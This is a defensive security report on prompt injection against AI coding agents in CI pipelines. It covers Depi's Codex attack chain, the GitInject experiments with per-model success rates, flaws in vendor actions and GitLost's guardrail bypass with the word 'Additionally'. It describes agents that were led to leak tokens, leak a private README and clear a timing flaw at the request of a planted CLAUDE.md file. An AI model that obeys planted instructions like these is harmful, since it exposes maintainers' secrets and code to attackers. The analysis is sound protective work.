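Cline replaced its stored npm token with OIDC, so it no longer has a long-lived npm token that somebody could steal or forget to revoke. Each new version also carries a provenance attestation, a signed record of the source commit and workflow run that produced it. The attestation does not prevent an unauthorized release, but users could notice that a version published from a laptop with a stolen token lacks one.

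Before Cline's staff treat a credential rotation as complete, they must now test that the old credential has stopped working or check that its fingerprint matches the one they meant to revoke. The company was also setting deadlines for answering security reports and hiring outside firms to audit its pipelines.

Cline's list of changes does not include a separate package name for nightly builds. If the nightly and production CLI still share a package, code that gets into the nightly job could still publish a production version while that job runs. Removing the cache closes the route Khan found into that job, but other routes remain, such as a malicious dependency.

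### The Codex issue labeller

OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public GitHub repository and distributes it through npm, where people download it millions of times a month. A workflow in that repository used Codex to label new issues. Pierre Martin and Garance de la Brosse, researchers at the security company Depi, attacked the workflow and published their account on November 11, 2026, under the handles Worty and Madder. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026) recounts that Depi's scanning product had flagged the workflow, but customers thought the warning was a mistake because they could not believe that Codex, of all tools, was vulnerable.

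OpenAI had been more careful than Cline. In a copy of the workflow file from April 2026, OpenAI's *Issue Labeler* used the same two-job split as the safer triage design for the example repository. An agent with a read-only token suggested labels, and a short script in a second job applied them. The script checked that it had received a list but did not compare the labels with an approved set.

The agent also ran in a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network connections a program can use, and the agent's own process could not read the job's GitHub tokens. But OpenAI's setup had two of the same weaknesses as Cline's, because any GitHub user could start the agent and the prompt contained the issue's full title and text.

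The attack Depi describes has more steps than the one on Cline because it had to get past the sandbox and OpenAI stored no npm token to steal. Alexander Antipov's article on the findings for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* ("The Codex sandbox did not hold the AI agent") (2026), distinguishes the steps Depi carried out from those it only described. The table below follows his account.

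| Step | Boundary that fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text in an issue makes the agent run commands | Between a stranger's text and OpenAI's instructions | Depi did this in its own test environment |
| The commands get out of the sandbox and read the job's tokens from the runner program's memory | Between the agent and the rest of its machine | Depi did this in its own test environment, with a looser sandbox setting than OpenAI's |
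| A build workflow with more authority loads altered files from the cache | Between a weak job and a stronger one | Described as a further step |
| The attacker creates a fake release, and a maintainer who deletes it sets off a workflow the attacker has prepared | Between building the software and releasing it | Described as a further step |
| That workflow obtains an OIDC token and publishes to npm | Between the approved release process and any other code that can use its identity | Not carried out |

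The fourth step depends on a maintainer deleting the release, so someone cleaning up a suspicious release would have helped the attacker. Antipov does not explain why a person is needed, but a likely reason is GitHub's rule that most events a job causes with its own GITHUB_TOKEN do not start further workflows. The rule does not apply when a maintainer deletes the release, because that is an ordinary user's action.

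### How much Depi demonstrated

Worty and Madder claim in their introduction that the flaw gave them control of the real npm package's publishing pipeline, and they stress that this was not a test environment. Shortly afterwards, they describe a potential path to compromise. The second description fits the evidence better, because they ran commands and extracted tokens in a test environment and did not release a malicious version of Codex. No evidence has emerged that anyone else released one.

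Depi also did not show that its sandbox escape would work in the mode OpenAI used, which only let the agent read files. Depi tested the escape in a mode that also let the agent write to its working folder. All the later steps depend on the escape, which might still have worked in the stricter mode.

The third step also depends on timing, because GitHub changed its cache rules on June 26, 2026. Since then, an attacker who stole the labelling job's cache credential could read the release jobs' cache but not write to it, because outsiders can start the labelling job. Antipov therefore treats this part of the chain as dependent on the particular workflow's permissions.

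Depi reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, a service that manages rewards for security findings. OpenAI paid an initial $1,000, and its final assessment was still pending in mid-November. The company also replaced the agent in the workflow with a plain request to a model through its Responses API, and gave the model no tools for running commands. A stranger can still cause the model to choose the wrong label, but the model can only return text, so there is no sandbox to escape. Codex users did not need to install a fix.

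### Which single change would have broken each chain

Four changes to the pipelines would each have affected at least one of the two attacks.

| Change | Effect on the Cline attack | Effect on the Codex attack |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent no shell | Stops it at the first step | Stops it at the first step |
| Keep stronger jobs away from a cache that the agent's job can write to | Stops it before the nightly job | Stops it after the theft of the job's tokens |
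| Store no publishing token | Prevents the release of February 17, but not a release from inside the nightly job | None, because OpenAI stored no npm token |
| Release from a separate repository | Stops it before the nightly job | Stops it before the build workflow |

Removing the shell is the best change for this task, because an agent does not need to run commands to label an issue. Khan advised Cline to also remove the agent's ability to write and edit files, so that it could only read files and make a few necessary calls to GitHub. Blocking edits matters because a later step in the same job might run a file that the agent has altered. OpenAI chose an even narrower design, replacing its agent with a single request to a model.

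An agent that fixes bugs is harder to restrict in this way because it has to run the project's tests. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* lists code review, release preparation and migrations among the tasks teams can give Codex in a pipeline. For such work, a sandbox may be the only barrier between the agent's commands and the rest of the job. Depi's test suggests that teams shouldn't rely on a sandbox alone when the runner keeps the job's tokens in memory on the same machine. A team whose agent needs the shell should assume the agent may escape the sandbox, and should make sure the job holds nothing worth stealing.

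A team can block this route by restricting which jobs write to the cache or which jobs load from it. GitHub's June rule restricts writing, and would have stopped the route from Cline's triage agent to the nightly job had it been in force in December 2025. It causes little disruption, since an affected job continues with a warning and can still load existing entries. Cline stopped its publishing workflows from loading anything from the cache. This also protects against altered files from a run that GitHub trusts, such as one on a merged change that brings in a malicious dependency. It makes builds slower, which Khan considers well worth it for a release. GitHub's `cache-mode` setting can prevent a single job from loading the cache.

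Cline removed caching from workflows that handle publishing credentials, but that rule would not have been enough for OpenAI. In the Codex attack, the altered files would have gone to a workflow that builds and tests the software, and the attacker would have worked towards the publishing credential from there. To guard against both kinds of attack, a team has to find every job that could create a release, push code or start the release workflow, and keep those jobs from using a cache that jobs with fewer permissions can write to.

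If Cline had not stored an npm token, it would have had no npm credential to revoke on February 9, and nobody could have used an old one to publish the CLI eight days later. An intruder would have had to publish while the nightly job was running or before the job's short-lived credential expired. That would have made an attack harder but not impossible. In the compromise of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, attackers misused a short-lived publishing credential inside the release job. The Codex attack targeted the same weakness. OpenAI used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a named workflow without a stored token, so Depi looked for a way to run code as that workflow.

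Cline's JetBrains plugin provides some direct evidence for using a separate release repository. Cline keeps the plugin in its own repository with separate publishing credentials, and the flaw in the triage workflow never exposed them. GitHub's caches belong to a repository, so files planted from the main repository could not have reached a release job in another one. A separate repository would also have helped OpenAI at the next step, because a fake release in the public repository would not by itself have started a workflow elsewhere. This protection would require that the release repository not respond automatically to every new tag or release in the public one.

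A second repository also gives the team two sets of settings and permissions to maintain. The release job still builds the code merged in the first repository, so if a reviewer approves a malicious change or an infected dependency there, the job will build and publish it with valid credentials.

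## Experiments on agents running in live pipelines

Nobody has established how Cline's token leaked, and Depi carried out only part of its attack on Codex. This makes it hard to tell from either case how often such attacks work or which settings stop them. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) investigated both questions in *GitInject* by attacking real GitHub workflows in repositories they had created for the purpose.

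### Real workflows in throwaway repositories

GitInject is an open-source test program. For each run, it creates a public repository, adds a workflow and its secrets, and opens a pull request or issue that contains planted instructions. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any project. Afterwards, GitInject checks the result, for example by looking for a token in a public comment, and deletes the repository. Such checks can't show whether a code review missed a flaw, so a language model judged those cases and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

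The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow, which left 23 combinations. In 15 of these, the attack worked against at least one model, and every provider had at least one workflow vulnerable to an attack the researchers rated high severity. They ran each attack five times per model. On GitHub, all five runs always had the same outcome.

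The researchers used the vendors' workflow files and changed only the Gemini one, switching it to pull_request_target so that the agent would have its model key when reviewing a pull request from a fork. All the agents started without a maintainer's approval. If approval had been required, a maintainer could have blocked every attack by withholding it, but the outside contributor would then have received no automatic review.

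### Text in a pull request and instructions in a file

The researchers planted instructions in two places. The simpler was the description of a pull request or issue, which the workflow copies into the agent's prompt as part of its task. The other was the configuration file in the repository where coding agents look for standing instructions, such as how to run the tests or which style to follow. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Codex reads AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md. The project's owners normally write this file, so the agent software presents its contents to the model as the owners' instructions. Anthropic's action includes an instruction for the model to always follow them.

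Before a review, the checkout step downloads the project with the proposed change already applied. If an outsider's pull request adds a CLAUDE.md file, the agent loads that file before reading the change. The outsider can therefore give instructions to the agent reviewing their code before anyone merges the pull request.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model. It leaves out the Cline workflow and an attack that only runs up costs.

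| Model | Through the text of a pull request or issue | Through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

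Six of the nine models refused every instruction planted in ordinary text, but seven followed instructions in the configuration file. To check that the file made the difference, the researchers gave those seven models the same instructions in ordinary text and in the file. The instructions worked only in the file in ten of fourteen comparisons, and in both places in the other four.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test, resisted both kinds of attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model tested, followed the file both times. Isbarov and colleagues consider two attacks per model too few to show that newer models are becoming more resistant, and they advise teams not to count on the next release. A model has little basis for telling a stranger's file from an owner's, because the software loads both in the same way. If the software gave these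 files no authority, they would no longer serve their purpose.

The researchers repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, using their own workflows. The configuration file attack worked in all five runs on both platforms. The attack using ordinary text failed on GitLab, as it had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face it stole a token in all five runs and corrupted a review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent does not separate a user's text from the owner's instructions, though they did not test this.

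### Which countermeasures worked

The researchers then added defences to the workflows and repeated the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see whether a defence made them less useful.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 9 | Review tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Checkout does not store its token | 6 | 5 |
| Agent has fewer tools, with no general shell | 5 | 4 |
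| Workflow removes Markdown (.md) files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| Only trusted authors can start the agent | 0 | 4 |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Token setting, fewer tools and no Markdown files | 2 | 4 |
| The same three, plus trusted authors only | 0 | 3 |

Only the token setting reduced the number of successful attacks without causing any review task to fail. GitHub's standard checkout action uses the job's GITHUB_TOKEN to download the code. By default, it saves the token on the runner so that later steps can push or fetch without logging in again. In the workflow that Isbarov and colleagues attacked, the action saved the token in the repository's own Git settings, in an encoding that anyone can reverse.

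This undermines a sandbox that hides credentials from the agent's commands. The sandbox in the Codex workflow blocked simpler attempts to read the token from an environment variable or send it to an outside server, but it let the agent read the project's files, including the Git settings. When the agent used GPT-4o mini, a request in the pull request's description was enough to make it post the token in a public comment.

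One extra setting stops the checkout action from saving the token:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v6
  with:
    persist-credentials: false
```

The setting stopped three attacks that stole the repository token. The researchers recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout action, with or without an agent. It did not interfere with the reviews in their tests, because a review does not push code. A job that does push would need to pass the token to the step that pushes.

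The setting removes only one copy of one credential. Google's Gemini workflow already used it, but a planted GEMINI.md still led the agent to a repository token elsewhere on the runner and to the Gemini API key. The Gemini software removes that key from the environment of the commands it starts, but the key remains in the main process, where a command could find it. Removing the shell stopped the attack on the key, but it also prevented the agent from doing one of the five review tasks, which needed a shell.

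Removing Markdown files stops planted instructions in CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md, but also hides genuine documentation changes from the reviewer. It may also stop being sufficient, because vendors decide which files their agents take instructions from, and a team that blocks a fixed list has to update it whenever a vendor adds a new kind. Gemini CLI also loads commands from TOML files, and Anthropic's action accepts custom tools written in Python or TypeScript, though the researchers did not test either as an attack route.

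The trusted-author rule stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, and the rule denies outsiders the service. It would therefore not suit a project that wants automatic reviews of outsiders' contributions. It also doesn't protect against a harmful configuration file that is already merged.

### A corrupted review needs no stolen credential

Four of the six attacks that still worked despite the token setting changed the agent's verdict on a pull request. In one, the pull request added a security module to a web project. The module compared secret values in a way that took slightly longer when more of a guess was correct, so an attacker could work out the secret from the timing. Claude found this flaw in an ordinary review. When the pull request also contained a CLAUDE.md file saying that a separate security team handled such comparisons, Claude reported that the comparison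 was fine and raised only minor points.

The agent stole nothing and used only permissions it was supposed to have. The harm came from a warning it left out, so stricter credentials and fewer tools made no difference. Preventing the agent from merging did not improve the review either, but it gave a person the chance to notice the flaw. If that person trusts the agent's verdict and merges the change, the build and publish jobs will process the flawed code with valid credentials.

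Most of the defences also failed to stop the cost attack, in which an outsider submits a pull request with the longest description GitHub allows and asks for a long answer, leaving the project to pay for the model. One such pull request cost $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7, or $0.32 when the model refused. The attack is more a nuisance than a danger to releases, but it worked on a model that had resisted all the other attacks.

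### Live runs compared with simulators

Most earlier tests of prompt injection ran in simulators, where the agent's commands go to a mock program instead of a real machine. Isbarov and colleagues compared results from three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with their own live results. They used 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 of which had succeeded on GitHub.

AgentDojo predicted only four of the 14 successes, and it wrongly predicted success for eight of the 55 attacks that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that all 69 attacks would fail, so they missed all 14 successes but still agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did (79.7% of the time against 73.9%).

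The simulators missed attacks because their mock shells contained no saved token to steal. AgentDojo also raised false alarms because it had no sandbox or network rules to stop attacks that GitHub would have stopped. The comparison probably overstates how unreliable simulators are in general, because six of the ten underlying tasks relied on details of a real runner that none of the three simulators was designed to reproduce. The researchers limit their criticism to this setting and expect a simulator with those details to do better.

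Live testing also ruled out one attack by outsiders. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest ideas, and one was to plant instructions in the log of a failed test. An agent that repairs failed builds would read the log and move a release tag to unreviewed code. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because it first checks a field that GitHub leaves empty for forks. Someone who can push a branch to the repository could still use the attack.

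### How much five runs prove

Five identical results are weak evidence of how often an attack works. By the researchers' calculation, an attack that failed five times could still have a success rate of 43%, and one that worked five times could have a rate as low as 57%. The failures deserve more caution than the successes because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, an attack that works one time in ten will fail all five attempts in 59% of tests, but an attacker who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

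The researchers also had a model rewrite the instructions for two attacks in ten ways and ran each version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All ten versions worked in the configuration file and none worked in the pull request's description. The main result is therefore less likely to depend on the original wording, at least for that model.

The results apply most directly to teams that have deliberately set up an agent to review strangers' code. An agent that depends on a stored model key would not work on a fork's pull request under the ordinary trigger. The Gemini test used pull_request_target, which GitHub now blocks by default in public repositories. An attacker who stole a repository token would also have to use it before its job ended. The researchers told the vendors about the attacks before publishing them, and the vendors may have fixed some since the tests.

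### How common unsafe workflows are

GitInject tested only five workflows on GitHub, so the survey by Wang and colleagues, which reports 496 confirmed flaws, gives a better idea of how often projects combine these parts unsafely. The survey calls a flaw prompt-to-agent if an outsider's text steers an agent's own tools, and prompt-to-script if the text influences an answer that a later script uses.

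Prompt-to-script flaws were about four times as common, with 419 cases against 103, and some workflows had both. Of the 496 cases, 393 used GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns text. A workflow can therefore be unsafe even if its model has no tools. OpenAI's replacement for the Codex issue labeller has the same general design, though its script only sets labels.

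The danger depends on what the script does with the answer. If it pastes the answer into a shell command, the runner may execute part of the answer as code, much as the elementary-data workflow did with a comment. In 391 of the cases, an outsider could influence a change on GitHub, such as a label, comment or edit. In 307, the affected path included running a command or tool.

The survey found 881 workflows with a path from an outsider's text to an agent or script, before accounting for access controls. Of these, 362 had an effective check on who could start the run. The AI action itself provided the check in 335 of those, while only 56 had one in the workflow file. Workflow authors seldom add their own protection, so the action's defaults matter a lot. Yet very few AI actions let a team control who can start them.

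Wang and colleagues confirmed the flaws by examining the workflows rather than attacking them. They formally reported 85 flaws to maintainers and received 26 responses. Maintainers accepted or fixed the problem in 24 of those cases. Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran workflows in test repositories with fake secrets, and report in *Comment and Control* that they could hijack 4,174 of 112,568 workflows.

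### Flaws in the vendors' own integrations

AI companies publish the actions that many of these workflows use, and during 2026 outside researchers found serious flaws in several of them. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes attacks on integrations from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed in April. In June, RyotaK (2026), a researcher at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, reported on Anthropic's claude-code-action in *Poisoning Claude Code*, and Microsoft (2026) also published a report on it.

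| Integration | Disclosed by | Boundary that failed | Credential at risk | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Guan | Between a pull request's title and the agent's instructions | Credentials in the review job | Anthropic blocked one tool |
| Gemini CLI Action | Guan | Between issue comments and the agent's instructions | Gemini API key | Google added warnings to the prompt |
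| GitHub Copilot agent | Guan | Between hidden text in an issue and the agent's instructions | Keys and tokens in the agent's environment | GitHub called it a known limitation of the design |
| claude-code-action | RyotaK | The check on who may start the agent | A token that can write to the repository | Anthropic stopped apps from starting the agent by default |
| Anthropic's example triage workflow | RyotaK | Between a job open to everyone and a job with more access | The triage token, then one that can write code | Anthropic hid the agent's public summary by default and made the agent ignore later edits to an issue |
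| claude-code-action | Microsoft | Between the agent's file-reading tool and its own process | Anthropic API key | Anthropic blocked the tool from reading certain system files |

Anthropic's action is one of the few that check who starts the agent, and by default it accepts only people with write access. RyotaK found that the check also let in every GitHub App, a kind of automated account, on the assumption that an administrator had installed it. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open issues in public repositories where nobody has installed it. A second check blocked this in only one of the action's two modes. Anthropic fixed the flaw four days after RyotaK reported it in January.

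The credential at risk had more access than the workflow file listed. The default workflow gave the job read-only access to code and issues, plus `id-token: write`, which lets it request an OIDC token. The action sends that token to Anthropic's server in exchange for a token belonging to Anthropic's GitHub app, which can write to the code and the workflow files. An outsider who steered the agent into revealing the values used to request the OIDC token could make the same exchange. To judge what an agent can reach, a team therefore needs to know which services accept the job's OIDC token and what they give in return, as well as what the `permissions` block allows. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action itself and reached the projects that use it.

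Anthropic's example triage workflow let anyone start the agent, with a token that could only read code and edit issues. RyotaK showed how an attacker could use that token to give instructions to a second workflow that trusted the maintainer and had more access. The attacker would first get the triage agent to reveal the token in a public summary of its work, then wait for a maintainer to open an issue asking Claude for help, and edit that issue before the second workflow's agent read it.

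RyotaK's work also casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' suggestion to give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text with a restricted command. The suggestion is meant to keep an outsider's words out of the maintainers' instructions. Anthropic's triage workflow already worked this way, and RyotaK could still mislead the agent with the text it fetched.

After RyotaK's reports, Anthropic began removing credentials from the environment of the commands the agent starts. Microsoft then found that this protection did not cover the agent's file-reading tool, which runs in the main process, outside the sandbox. The tool could open a system file listing that process's environment, including the Anthropic API key. In Microsoft's test, the model altered the key slightly before printing it, so GitHub's secret scanner did not recognise it. Anthropic blocked access to such files in May,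 six days after Microsoft's report. A similar gap exposed the Gemini key in GitInject, because the Gemini software also protected its commands but not its main process.

Some fixes were narrower still. Guan told SecurityWeek that his attack on Claude Code Security Review still works in principle, because Anthropic blocked one tool instead of allowing only those that a review needs. Google added warnings but left Gemini's tools unchanged. Guan also got past three further protections that GitHub had put around Copilot, which ThreatCluster's copy of his post lists as environment filtering, secret scanning and a network firewall. A person had to assign the issue to Copilot first, but could easily have missed the instructions because they were in a comment that GitHub does not display.

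All three companies paid Guan for his findings, but none of them published a security advisory at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Without an advisory, teams that lock their actions to a fixed version, as they should, may not know to update a vulnerable one. In August, the security company Novee presented more critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Novee found them in the vendors' own repositories with default settings.

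RyotaK has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system and advises teams not to let everyone start the agent, even if its permissions are limited. Microsoft recommends more generally that no single workflow should let an agent read untrusted text, access secrets, and also change things or communicate with the outside. The example repository's triage job breaks this rule because it reads strangers' issues, holds a model key and can edit issues. Moving the labelling to a separate job would remove the agent's write access, but the team would still have to prevent the agent from leaking the key through the network or a public log.

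## GitHub Agentic Workflows: an agent job with no write access

A team that separates an agent from secrets and write access by hand, as OpenAI partly did with its issue labeller, has to write the checks between the jobs itself. GitHub Agentic Workflows generates the separate jobs and many of the checks. A maintainer describes a task in a Markdown file that begins with a block of settings, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow that runs Copilot, Claude or Codex. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), the tool became generally available for every repository on github.com on October 28, 2026.

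### A design that assumes the agent will misbehave

GitHub explained its reasoning in *Under the hood* (March 2026). GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use. An ordinary Actions job is a single trust domain, so GitHub divides the agent's work among several jobs and containers to limit the damage even when the model follows a stranger's instructions.

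The compiler enforces part of this design before the workflow receives any text from outsiders. In its default strict mode, it rejects a workflow that gives the agent's job permission to write to the repository. It also requires an explicit list of the sites the agent may contact and pins each third-party action to an exact commit.

### One issue from start to finish

Suppose a stranger opens an issue in `acme/shop` to report that the checkout page crashes. GitHub's *Security Architecture* gives the order of the jobs that follow:

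1. A pre-activation job checks the role of the person who started the run. For a public issue tracker, the team has to let everyone through.
2. An activation job cleans the issue's text. It disables @mentions, neutralizes HTML tags and removes links to sites that the team has not approved.
3. The agent job starts with a token that can only read. The agent reads GitHub through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. To post a comment, it calls a tool on a second MCP server, which saves the request in a file. The agent then exits, and nothing has changed on GitHub.
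4. A detection job gives that file to a second AI agent, along with the original prompt and any code changes. This agent looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the task. It has no write permissions, and if it reports a threat, the workflow stops.
5. A safe-outputs job checks the request against the team's settings, cleans its text and posts the comment.
6. A conclusion job collects the results and writes a summary.

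The saved request is structured data, and for this issue it could be as short as this:

```json
{"type": "add_comment", "body": "This looks like a bug in checkout. Suggested label: bug."}
```

The job that posts the comment still needs the broad `issues: write` permission. But the agent has stopped by then, and the script that holds the permission performs only the types of action the team has declared.

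Some of these checks are much more dependable than others. Fixed code counts the requests and compares their types and targets with the settings, so persuasive wording can't affect the result. The detection job uses a model, by default from the same AI engine as the first agent, to read text that an outsider may have influenced, so an attack that misleads the first agent might also mislead this model. The cleaning in step 2 removes suspicious formatting but doesn't remove malicious instructions written in plain English.

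### Keeping keys out of the agent's container

The agent job still needs a key for the model provider and a token for reading GitHub. Earlier attacks on Anthropic's and Google's software took model keys from the agent's main process. To guard against this, GitHub runs the parts of the job in separate containers, which share the runner but have their own processes and restricted access to its files.

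| Container | What it holds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Neither the model key nor the tools' tokens | Runs the agent and its commands |
| API proxy | The model key, for the AI engines it supports | Forwards the agent's requests to the model provider |
| MCP gateway | Tokens for GitHub and other tools | Starts the tool servers and forwards the agent's calls |
| Firewall | The list of approved sites | Blocks the agent's other connections |

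The model key is in another container, so a command that searches the agent's process for it would find nothing. GitHub warns that the proxy does not authenticate individual callers inside the agent's container, so hostile code there could still use the model at the team's expense during the run, but it could not steal the key for later use.

The separation of files is less complete. Coding agents need compilers and other programs already on the runner, and installing them again in the container would be slow and require more network access. In March, GitHub described giving the agent a read-only view of the runner's whole disk, with empty folders covering selected paths. *Security Architecture* describes a mode that shows the agent fewer system folders but lets it read and write the home directory. If an earlier step in the job saved a login there, the agent might be able to read it, so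 a team should avoid logging in to anything before the agent starts.

GitHub makes an exception to the rule against write permissions by allowing `id-token: write` in an agentic workflow. The compiler prints a reminder to check the cloud provider's trust policy but does not block the workflow, so a wildcard in that policy could still give the agent's job the right to deploy.

### A triage job that may post one comment

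Suppose the example team wants its agent to suggest a label in one comment and do nothing else. These are the settings that limit the agent:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
tools:
  github:
    repos: "acme/shop"
    min-integrity: none       # the agent must read strangers' issues
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
    target: "triggering"      # only the issue that started the run
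    max-links: 1
  mentions: false
  noop: false
  report-missing-tool: false
  report-missing-data: false
  report-failure-as-issue: false
```

The last four lines turn off reports that GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists as on by default. These reports let the agent explain that it had nothing to do or lacked a tool or data, and let the workflow open an issue when a run fails. With these reports off, GitHub treats the run as a failure if the agent decides not to comment, and the team has to check the workflow's logs to find out why. The workflow may also post a status comment that the agent does not write.

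Deleting the whole `safe-outputs` block would still leave the agent a way to write, because GitHub by default lets it request one new issue per run.

The `min-integrity` line removes the filter that normally limits an agent in a public repository to content from owners, members and collaborators. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) reports that automatic access rules for its MCP server became generally available on March 19. These rules suit an agent that summarizes the team's own work, but a triage agent has to read what strangers write. The `repos` line keeps a different limit in place. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that this setting can narrow a token's access but never widen it.

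The team can later let the agent apply labels itself by adding `add-labels` with a list of allowed labels. The writing job would then reject any other label, a check that the script in OpenAI's labeller lacked. The team can also block labels that start other workflows. With `staged: true`, GitHub shows what the agent would have done without doing it, so the team can test these settings first.

Even with these settings, an outsider who steers the agent can influence what the comment says. The comment could give users bad advice in the project's name, or link to a malicious GitHub repository, since GitHub's own addresses are always approved. `max: 1` limits the agent to one such comment per run, but an outsider can start another run by opening another issue.

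### GitLost: a private file in a permitted comment

In July 2026, the security company Noma Security used an attack it named GitLost to show how much harm one permitted comment can do. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when somebody assigned an issue, and its agent could reply with a comment. The agent could also read other repositories in the organization, including private ones. The newsletter ipenewsletter attributes that access to an optional personal access token that the workflow used.

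Noma's test issue looked like a request from a vice president of sales and asked, among other things, about the README file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents publicly. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that GitHub had guardrails against this, but that adding the word "Additionally" to the request got past them.

The boundary between private and public repositories failed here, because the agent could read from a private repository and publish in a public one. The separation between proposing and writing still worked: the agent requested a type of comment that the settings allowed, and the writing job posted it. A filter that looks for passwords and keys would not block an ordinary README.

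Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the attack to misconfiguration. That seems right, since the job's built-in token works only in its own repository and could not have read the private file. But the design lets teams supply a broader token, and a maintainer could easily take "read-only" to mean harmless. Noma proposed adding a warning about sharing keys between repositories to GitHub's documentation, but GitHub had not added it when The Next Web wrote about the flaw.

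The example team could prevent this leak by giving the agent no token for any other repository. GitLost was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. Isbarov and colleagues measured success rates in other vendors' workflows, and those rates do not apply to this design.

### Permitted actions that no person reviews

A team can also lose much of the protection through its own configuration. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the safeguards do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. Since March, maintainers have been able to put their own scripts for handling the agent's requests directly in the workflow's settings. A careless script could run part of the agent's text as code.

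Some of GitHub's ready-made outputs are powerful too. GitHub states that a workflow can publish content or merge pull requests automatically, depending on its settings.

| Output the team permits | What a misled agent could do | How the team can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| `merge-pull-request` (experimental) | Merge a change that passes the required policy checks | Leave it out, or require a person's review before any merge |
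| `submit-pull-request-review` | Approve a pull request | Allow only comments, with `allowed-events: [COMMENT]` |
| `approve-workflow-run` | Release a workflow run that is waiting for approval | Leave it out |
| `dispatch-workflow` | Start a workflow on the team's list | Keep release and deployment workflows off the list |

`approve-workflow-run` lets an agent make a decision that GitHub meant for a person. A person should keep making that decision, especially in a repository where tests can still access secrets.

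A team can require human approval before the job with write access runs by assigning that job to an environment with a required reviewer. This would make little sense for a triage comment, which the reviewer could write just as quickly, but it is reasonable for an agent that changes code.

The detection job can also trigger a review. If a workflow is set to merge its own pull requests automatically, GitHub suspends the automatic merge when the detector advises caution. GitHub warns that requesting a review does not mean the repository's rules require one, so the team has to set that rule on the branch. After the detector blocks a run, a maintainer can still replay its saved requests, and may make that final decision in a hurry.

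### What coding work adds

GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes how an agent can submit a bug fix without permission to push. The agent makes its commits on the runner, and GitHub saves the changes as a patch file. After the agent exits, a separate job applies the patch to a new branch and opens a pull request. By default the pull request is a draft, and the agent cannot override that setting.

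Unless the team allows it, the writing job rejects patches that change certain files, including workflow files, dependency lists and agents' configuration files such as CLAUDE.md. A hijacked agent therefore cannot easily add a malicious dependency or leave instructions for the next agent. The team can have GitHub open an issue for a person to review instead of rejecting the patch. It can also limit the agent to a named set of files, which works well for tasks such as documentation.

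The list does not protect ordinary source code, where bug fixes usually go. A hijacked agent can still propose a subtle backdoor there, and only the detector or a reviewer might notice it. The restrictions also interfere with some useful work. An agent that updates dependencies has to change the protected dependency lists, and one that installs packages needs access to a package registry. Every site the team adds to the firewall's allowlist is another possible way to leak data the agent can read.

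By default, a pull request from an agentic workflow does not start the repository's tests, but a team can supply an extra token that pushes an empty commit to start them. The agent's code then runs in the ordinary test job, outside the agent's containers and firewall, which is another reason to keep secrets out of that job.

### How other agents write to a repository

*The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, by the security company Wiz, assesses how well the actions published by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI control who can give the agent input and limit the damage if an injection succeeds. The actions have a built-in check on who may start the agent, but Wiz found ways for outside bots to bypass it in OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Agentic Workflows also checks who starts a run, but most of its design is meant to limit the damage from a successful injection.

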